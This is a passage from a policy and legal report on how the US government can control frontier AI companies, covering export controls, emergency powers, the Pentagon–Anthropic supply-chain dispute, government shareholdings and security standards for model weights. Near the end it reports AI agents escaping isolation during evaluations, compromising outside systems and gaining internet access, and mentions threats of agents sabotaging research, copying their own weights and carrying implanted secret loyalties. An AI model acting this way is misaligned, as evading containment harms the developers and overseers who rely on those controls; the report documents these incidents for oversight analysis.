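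The legal basis for applying such a letter to a hosted model is doubtful. The June letter cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That provision is written for technologies that several departments have already identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes public comment.

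The meaning of "release" is another problem. A deemed export happens when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, but a user of a hosted model sees only its answers, never its weights. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considers whether the Commerce Department could rely on the answers, which the company does release. But the letter covered the models themselves, and BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could instead have put the models on its control list, as the Biden administration did with the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

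A company that thinks a letter is unlawful has few ways to challenge it in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies, so the company would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so few executives would ignore the letter while they waited for a ruling.

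Export controls have two large gaps. They do not apply to American citizens who use an American model in the United States, and they generally do not apply to software that its developer has published without restrictions, such as openly released weights.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the president can investigate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. For example, he can order cloud companies not to serve a foreign military or stop a foreign investor from buying shares in an AI lab.

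The government has already tried to use IEEPA to monitor AI training. Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed extending this to domestic customers who used frontier-scale computing power. That extension would be hard to base on IEEPA, which applies only to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad.

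Congress also limited the act in 1988 and 1994, barring the president from using it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The act's examples include films, photographs and compact disks. In 2020 federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that a model's answers are information, and perhaps that the weights are too. The government would reply that the Treasury Department has long excluded much export-controlled software from the exemption. No court has settled how the exemption applies to AI models.

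Experts disagree about how useful IEEPA is. The Institute for Law & AI ranks it among the more promising laws for overseeing AI, and the Center for American Progress includes it in a list of White House tools. Lawfare considers only whether a president could make companies submit models for vetting, and it fairly quickly dismisses both IEEPA and the wartime powers in the Communications Act of 1934. These views are probably compatible, since IEEPA is much better suited to restricting foreign buyers than to restricting an American company's own use of its models.

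### Secrecy orders and data born secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when an inventor files for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the commissioner can renew it, and some continue for decades. The inventor can claim compensation for losses the order causes. An inventor who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

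In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew it after a public outcry. An AI company can usually avoid such an order by protecting its training methods as trade secrets instead of filing for patents. Even if it filed and received an order, it could still use the method itself, though the order would restrict what it could tell others.

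The Atomic Energy Act goes much further in a narrow field. Data about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of bomb material or its use to generate energy are "Restricted Data" and are secret from the moment someone creates them, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In 1979 a federal judge used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case when other publications printed similar material.

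An AI model that worked out a new nuclear weapon design might produce Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and its developer would then have to protect that information. The act does not cover methods for training the model, or the model's ability to find software flaws or design a virus. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a precedent for a new law that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research. It points out that physicists began the secrecy in nuclear science. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others chose not to publish some results, including evidence that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

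### Limits on what the president can order

A president has little power over private property at home without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the power to do this. Two statutes allowed seizures at the time, one of them the Defense Production Act (DPA), but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

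Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He placed Truman's order in the weakest group because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes. An order to halt an AI model would probably fall in the uncertain middle group, because Congress has said so little about frontier AI.

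A statute may not be enough either, because under the major questions doctrine an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's control over power plants. In February 2026 the court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Mark and Scher conclude that a system requiring approval for AI models would need a new law, and they worry that even then normal rulemaking might be too slow. The government could respond that courts should defer to the president on national security, a reason Justice Brett Kavanaugh has given for not applying the doctrine in that area.

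The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, even temporarily. The government seized coal mines in 1943 to end a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it pay for one company's losses from that period. The court held in a 1984 case about a pesticide maker's research data that trade secrets are also property, so the government might owe an AI company money if it published the company's training methods. The clause would almost certainly rule out Ackerman's seizure without payment.

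When a regulation only reduces the value of property, courts decide whether it is a taking by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

### Code, weights and outputs as speech

AI companies could also argue that restrictions on their models violate the First Amendment. The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Bernstein sued, saying he could not teach his own work or publish it online. A federal district court agreed that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also ruled for him.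 But the panel's opinion covered only source code, which people can read, and not object code, the version meant for machines. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. A researcher can learn an idea by reading an algorithm, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a human reader. They think it also protects text that people produce with a model, just as it protects text written with any other tool, but gives the model no rights. Courts have barely begun to consider these questions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

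Even if a court treated a model as speech, the government might still be able to require approval before release. Mark and Scher compare this to other licensing systems that courts have accepted. Under a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship, the licensing body must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. They add that a law should state exactly when a developer is entitled to approval, to avoid claims that officials denied developers a fair procedure.

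Classifying research would be much harder to defend. Banning the publication of a scientific paper is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It might be able to show this for instructions to build a bomb, but hardly for a general method that makes training more efficient. Two writers who favor tighter control made these predictions, and the distinction between algorithms and weights may prove less stable than they expect.

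### A request for a 60-day delay

Suppose a company in California has finished training a new model and wants its engineers to start using it on Monday to write code and help design the next one. A Commerce Department official believes the company has not tested the model enough and wants the company to wait 60 days. The servers are in the United States, and nobody outside the company will have access to the model.

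The official can first demand the test results under section 705 of the DPA. The company would probably have to comply, but it could use the model while preparing its answer. A rated contract would not stop the company from using the model either. The government might order so much computing time for its own tests that the company had little left, but this would be expensive, and any spare chips could still run the model.

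The allocation power looks better on paper, because Commerce Department regulations provide for directives that prohibit the use of particular services or facilities. In theory, such a directive could bar the company from running the model for 60 days. But the same regulations reserve allocation for shortages, when priority orders cannot meet defense needs. The official's complaint is that the model is too dangerous, not that it is in short supply, so a court would probably see that the government was using a supply law to regulate safety.

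The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not apply because there is no foreign threat or transaction. The Invention Secrecy Act does not apply because there is no patent application, and the Atomic Energy Act would apply only if the model produced nuclear data.

An export control letter would be the most effective order. The official could require a license before any foreign employee used the model, and the government normally has up to 90 days to decide on an application. American staff could keep working, but the company would have to separate them from foreign colleagues who might reach the model through shared coding tools or automated agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns about this indirect access in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If a third of the research team were on visas, the company might find it easier to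 wait. The letter would still have the weaknesses described above, and its stated purpose of keeping technology from foreigners would have little to do with the official's real concern.

If the company sued, a constitutional claim for compensation would be weak after the Lake Tahoe case. A First Amendment claim would also be weak, because the order would concern weights that the company was using as a tool. The better argument, under *Youngstown*, would be that no statute authorizes the delay. A judge could block the order within days, but if the judge hesitated, the 60-day delay might end before the case was decided.

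The official's remaining option is to ask the company to wait. The official could propose a formal voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but these take time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's pandemic agreement on medical supplies did not take effect until August 2020. A telephone call is faster and needs no legal authority. HSF Kramer sees AI oversight moving in this direction, through existing laws and informal coordination. The company may well agree, because the same department decides on its export licenses and can send it a letter at any time. If the company refuses, no law plainly requires it to wait.

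## Control through contracts, blacklisting and minority shareholdings

A government that cannot order an AI company to do something can sometimes use its position as a customer to get the company to do it. The Pentagon can insist on particular contract terms and take its business elsewhere if a company refuses them. The government can also buy part of a company and negotiate special rights along with the shares. The Trump administration has done both, and its use of contracts led to an ongoing court fight with Anthropic.

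### Selling AI to the military

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how Anthropic became a military supplier. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it the Top Secret clearance it needed for classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

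These approvals give officials leverage, because a company without them cannot do classified work. They also make a supplier hard to replace quickly. When the Pentagon later decided to remove Claude from its systems, it gave itself 180 days to do so.

The contracts also govern what the customer may do with the model. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones, permitting offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

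### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

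Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because Congress wrote the existing laws before AI changed what surveillance could do, so a promise to obey them would do little to protect Americans. Claude might also collect more information about people than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

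The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael doubted that the software would keep working if the company disapproved of a mission. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

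Until then this was an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller, and either could have walked away. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since invoking the act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

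Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

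OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had reason to criticize a competitor that was taking his customer, but some OpenAI employees also sided with Anthropic in court. They joined Google employees in a brief listed on the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

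Negotiations continued after the designation. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", two days after writing a memorandum that described the company as an unacceptable national security threat.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two designation letters, each under a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that foreign spies and other enemies would tamper with military computer systems. Before excluding a supplier under it, the defense secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. Under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a company has 60 days to challenge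 an exclusion and must file directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
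| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

Neither law supported the broadest part of Hegseth's announcement. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The announcement still frightened Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company about it. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

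Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of its $200 million agreement. Although the company made this estimate for a lawsuit, it shows why blacklisting is so much more powerful than canceling a contract. A blacklisted company can lose other customers as well as the Pentagon's money.

### The court rulings

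Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to use it. The government was meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

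Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, thought this ruling gave too little weight to the Pentagon's practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a military that depends on a supplier faces uncertainty if that supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing authorized national security work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The company's motives did not matter under the 2018 act. Katsas answered the point about installed models by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. He also concluded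 that the Pentagon was not punishing speech, because it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the surrounding words in the statute include "sabotage". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Katsas was right that a buyer of AI depends on how the developer trains the next version, which is true of every AI supplier. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that it had refused the Pentagon's terms and said so publicly.

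On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

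If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon will have gained a good deal of control over how the military may use AI, but none over how companies train their models or when they release them to the public. It used its power as a customer to remove safety restrictions, whereas most proposals for soft nationalization assume officials will want to add them.

### Passive stakes, board seats and golden shares

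A board seat gives the government more control than a passive stake, which provides income but no say in decisions, and less than a golden share, which provides a veto. The government's representative can see confidential plans and vote on them, but the other directors can outvote the representative.

The government's best-known passive stake is in Intel. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, the government acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, much of it grants Intel was already due to receive. The 9.9 percent stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and, with limited exceptions, votes as the board recommends. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes this kind of arrangement as "ownership without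 governance".

In an older precedent, the Treasury bought shares in banks to stabilize them during the 2008 financial crisis. The Roosevelt Institute's *Take Equity Stakes for Public Purposes* notes that the first of these programs did not specify how the banks should use the money.

U.S. Steel is the opposite case. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the US government received a single golden share. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent for decisions such as moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or, for some years, closing plants. The administration used the share within months, in the dispute over the Illinois plant that Thierer cites. According to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*, U.S. Steel had intended to keep paying the workers there after production stopped, but that did not satisfy the administration.

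The Intel deal was also partly coercive. Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes government stakes in companies, points out that Intel agreed to the deal after Trump had called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to be fired. Trump had that influence before the government owned any shares, so not all of Washington's power over Intel comes from the stake.

### Forty companies, and OpenAI's offer

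Writing for Lawfare in November 2026, Lisa Klaassen put the number of companies with federal stakes at 40, in industries that include chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy. She took the figure from DeHaven (2026), a Cato post titled *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. The government publishes no official list, and Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, reports that there is no consensus on the total. Still, the number has clearly grown since February, when an essay by Cato Institute (2026) counted only 12 companies.

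American governments used to treat such holdings as reluctant, temporary responses to a crisis, according to Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026). Klaassen argues that the new ones are attempts to gain control, with no plan for selling the shares. That seems true of U.S. Steel but is harder to argue for Intel, where the government accepted weak voting rights. A later administration could still try to use the stakes differently. Progressives are already considering how they might use them after the 2028 election, according to Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026).

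The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 about giving the government a 5 percent stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and says the company had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares to a "public wealth fund" that would pass on some of the returns from AI to citizens, at no cost to taxpayers. No agreement appears to have become public since.

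Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer of shares in AI companies, which he values at $7 trillion, according to The Nation (2026). The magazine supports public stakes but considers the money a fairly small part of the case for them, partly because the shares would lose most of their value if AI turned out to be a bubble.

### Why one share can outweigh 5 percent

Suppose an AI company pays out $10 billion a year in dividends. If the government holds 5 percent of the shares, it receives $500 million a year. If those shares are non-voting, the government has no say in electing the board, and so no formal influence on the people who decide when to release a model.

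The voting rights from a 5 percent stake would give the government only limited control. If every shareholder voted on a proposal that needed a simple majority, the government's shares would decide the result only if between about 47.4 and 52.6 percent of the other shares were voted in favor. Shareholders also rarely vote on anything as specific as a model release. The government's percentage would shrink as the company issued shares to raise money. If the company increased its total number of shares by a quarter by selling new ones to other investors, the government's 5 percent would become 4 percent.

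Now suppose the government holds a single golden share instead. With an ordinary dividend, the share would pay $10 a year. But if the charter barred the company from releasing a frontier model or transferring the model weights without the holder's consent, the government would have a deployment veto that issuing new shares would not weaken.

A golden share gives its holder only a veto, and only over the decisions listed in the company's charter. The government could block a release but could not order the company to run more safety tests, although it could make them a condition of its consent. If the charter listed only public releases, the company could still use a blocked model internally to build the next one.

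## Mandatory security standards for model weights and training systems

A golden share could let a government stop an AI company from handing over its model weights, but it would not prevent theft. Preventing theft takes daily work inside the company, and some companies are asking governments to require it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes security duties for the company and its largest competitors, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to make frontier developers secure the systems they control.

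### What companies have to protect

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. A company's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for training better models, could help a rival for longer. They are also harder to guard, and RAND has identified 44 ways to steal them. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these secrets are spread across source code, documents, messages and what staff know, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

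Training systems need protection from tampering as well as theft. An intruder who could change a model during training might give it the secret loyalties that Forethought worries about, and its users might never notice. Anthropic's framework puts malicious changes to the weights in the same category of incident as their theft.

Employees are a particular problem because they are already past many of the defenses. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

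### RAND's five security levels

The scale Belfield uses comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 methods of attack and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The table shows the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably stop, and roughly the most resources that attacker could put into one operation.

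| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
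| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The security levels are unevenly spaced. An attacker at the fifth level can spend a hundred times as much as one at the fourth, so a company that has reached SL4 may still lose its weights to a determined government.

RAND recommends, among other defenses, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a gigabit per second. If the hardware let out only a megabit per second, copying would take about 93 days, which would give the company time to notice. The limit is harder to apply to servers that answer millions of customers, and it does little to protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit on a single page.

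Later work has concentrated on the top level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn it into requirements, meant to keep AI data centers both secure and productive. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a national "sprint" to reach SL5. RAND's 2026 report adds a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic secrets, but RAND calls it descriptive rather than prescriptive, so it doesn't set a target level for companies or regulators.

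It is hard to know how secure the companies are now because they do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate, and said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, internal and external break-in tests, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Many large software companies take the same measures, which do not show whether OpenAI could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

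### A mandatory standard, step by step

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but a regulator still has to decide what is adequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices under European and Californian rules. Anthropic's framework, written mainly for the US government, shows what a more detailed law might look like.

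The law would first have to define who must comply. Anthropic proposes covering any developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold. The financial test exempts universities and small firms, but it would also exempt a startup that trained a dangerous model cheaply, even though that model's weights would be just as useful to a thief. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

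Anthropic's proposal would require a company to have a security program covering its weights, the systems that train and run its models, its partners' access and its internal development processes. The program would have to protect against outsiders and insiders and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". The proposal doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much security to require. It could have specified a RAND level, such as SL3 now and SL4 for more dangerous models. A fixed level could be out of reach or soon out of date, but without one, a company and a regulator could argue for years about what is proportionate.

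The company would then have to test its defenses regularly by hiring or assigning people to try to steal the weights and secrets, break into the training systems and abuse an employee's access. It would tell the agency what kinds of problems they found and its progress in fixing them. If testers discovered a poorly protected copy of the weights, the agency might learn only that the company had fixed a problem with access controls. Officials could ask for detailed documents about the security program, and Anthropic supports trials of tests that the government runs alone or jointly with a company.

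In a separate audit, someone independent of the company would examine access records, interview staff and confirm that the promised controls were working. Anthropic's proposal is weak here because it would bring in independent evaluators to assess the risks from models but does not clearly require them to audit security. Each company would instead certify annually that it had followed its own safety framework, which must describe its security program in general terms. Cheng and Katzke's list goes further and includes government audits with simulated attacks. Inspectors stationed inside a company could check on it between audits.

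If someone stole or maliciously altered the weights, the company would have to report it within 15 days of discovering the incident or having good reason to believe one had occurred. That is slow, since a thief could be running the model long before the government heard about the theft. Stealing an algorithmic secret would not trigger this duty, because the definition of a reportable incident mentions only weights.

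Under the framework, the agency could seek fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The listed violations are false statements and failures to evaluate models, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but they don't include weak security. A company that protected its weights poorly but described its program honestly and reported any theft on time might pay nothing. Lawmakers who wanted a binding standard would therefore have to add a penalty for failing to meet it.

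### What only a state can add

A company can buy locks, hire guards and pay professional hackers to test its network, but it cannot intercept a foreign agency's communications to learn that the agency is targeting one of the company's engineers. Intelligence services sometimes know this, but they can usually share the details only with people who have security clearances.

The government also has an advantage in testing. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the top attackers as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so a private testing firm cannot convincingly imitate them, but the NSA's hackers might.

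The government's other main contribution is vetting employees. Employers can check references and criminal records, but government investigators can also search intelligence files, question acquaintances, and examine debts and foreign contacts that someone might exploit. American clearances normally go only to citizens who need one for government work, so requiring clearances for everyone with access to the weights would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on. It would also let officials decide who may hold some of the most important jobs in the industry. Clearing only the few people who administer the systems storing the weights would be much less disruptive, but it would leave most algorithmic secrets with staff the government had not vetted.

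### Distillation

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers send many questions to a strong model and train their own on the answers. The resulting model is an imitation, but building it costs them much less than doing all the research themselves.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the six extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, over millions of exchanges. The agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own model, Kimi-K3. They accept that distillation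 is a legitimate research technique, but say these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and used "transfer stations", a gray market of intermediaries, to get around geographic restrictions.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. A White House memo made similar accusations in April 2026, and the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

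Even SL5 would not stop distillation, because it protects the weights and distillers need only the model's answers. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is roughly a thousand tokens each, and a single exchange of that length looks like ordinary work, so companies have to look for patterns across many accounts. The agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts and networks, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with cloud platforms and each other. Altered answers could harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. Sharing information seems more promising, since distillers deliberately spread their requests over several providers, and Anthropic's framework would create channels for this sharing. The surest protection is to keep a model off the market, so a government worried about distillation has a reason to favor secrecy.

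### Containing a company's own agents

An AI agent working inside a company has access to its systems, much as an employee does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such agents could sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside computers. Security therefore has to restrict the models' access to computer systems as well as people's access to the models.

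In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new procedures in August. Monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and staff would pause the run if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

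On September 20 another agent gained limited internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. That is longer than the August procedure seems to allow. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements had been insufficient.

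OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and added two independent layers of protection. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. In October, the company said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

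OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to continually test the barriers around its research systems. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Internal use is riskier in one respect, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's good behavior.

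Cheng and Katzke's list of containment measures ends with a federal off switch. OpenAI has now built much of what such a switch would need, but the company controls it and decided when its own pause should end. Anthropic's reporting rule might not have required OpenAI to report these incidents to the government. The rule covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It covers deception of the developer only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that neither incident qualified.

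### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Tight security can also hide mistakes, because fewer employees may see a project and recognize that something is wrong. METR wants strong protection long before release, but warns that developing models in secret adds to the danger, because the public bears a risk it has not heard of or agreed to.

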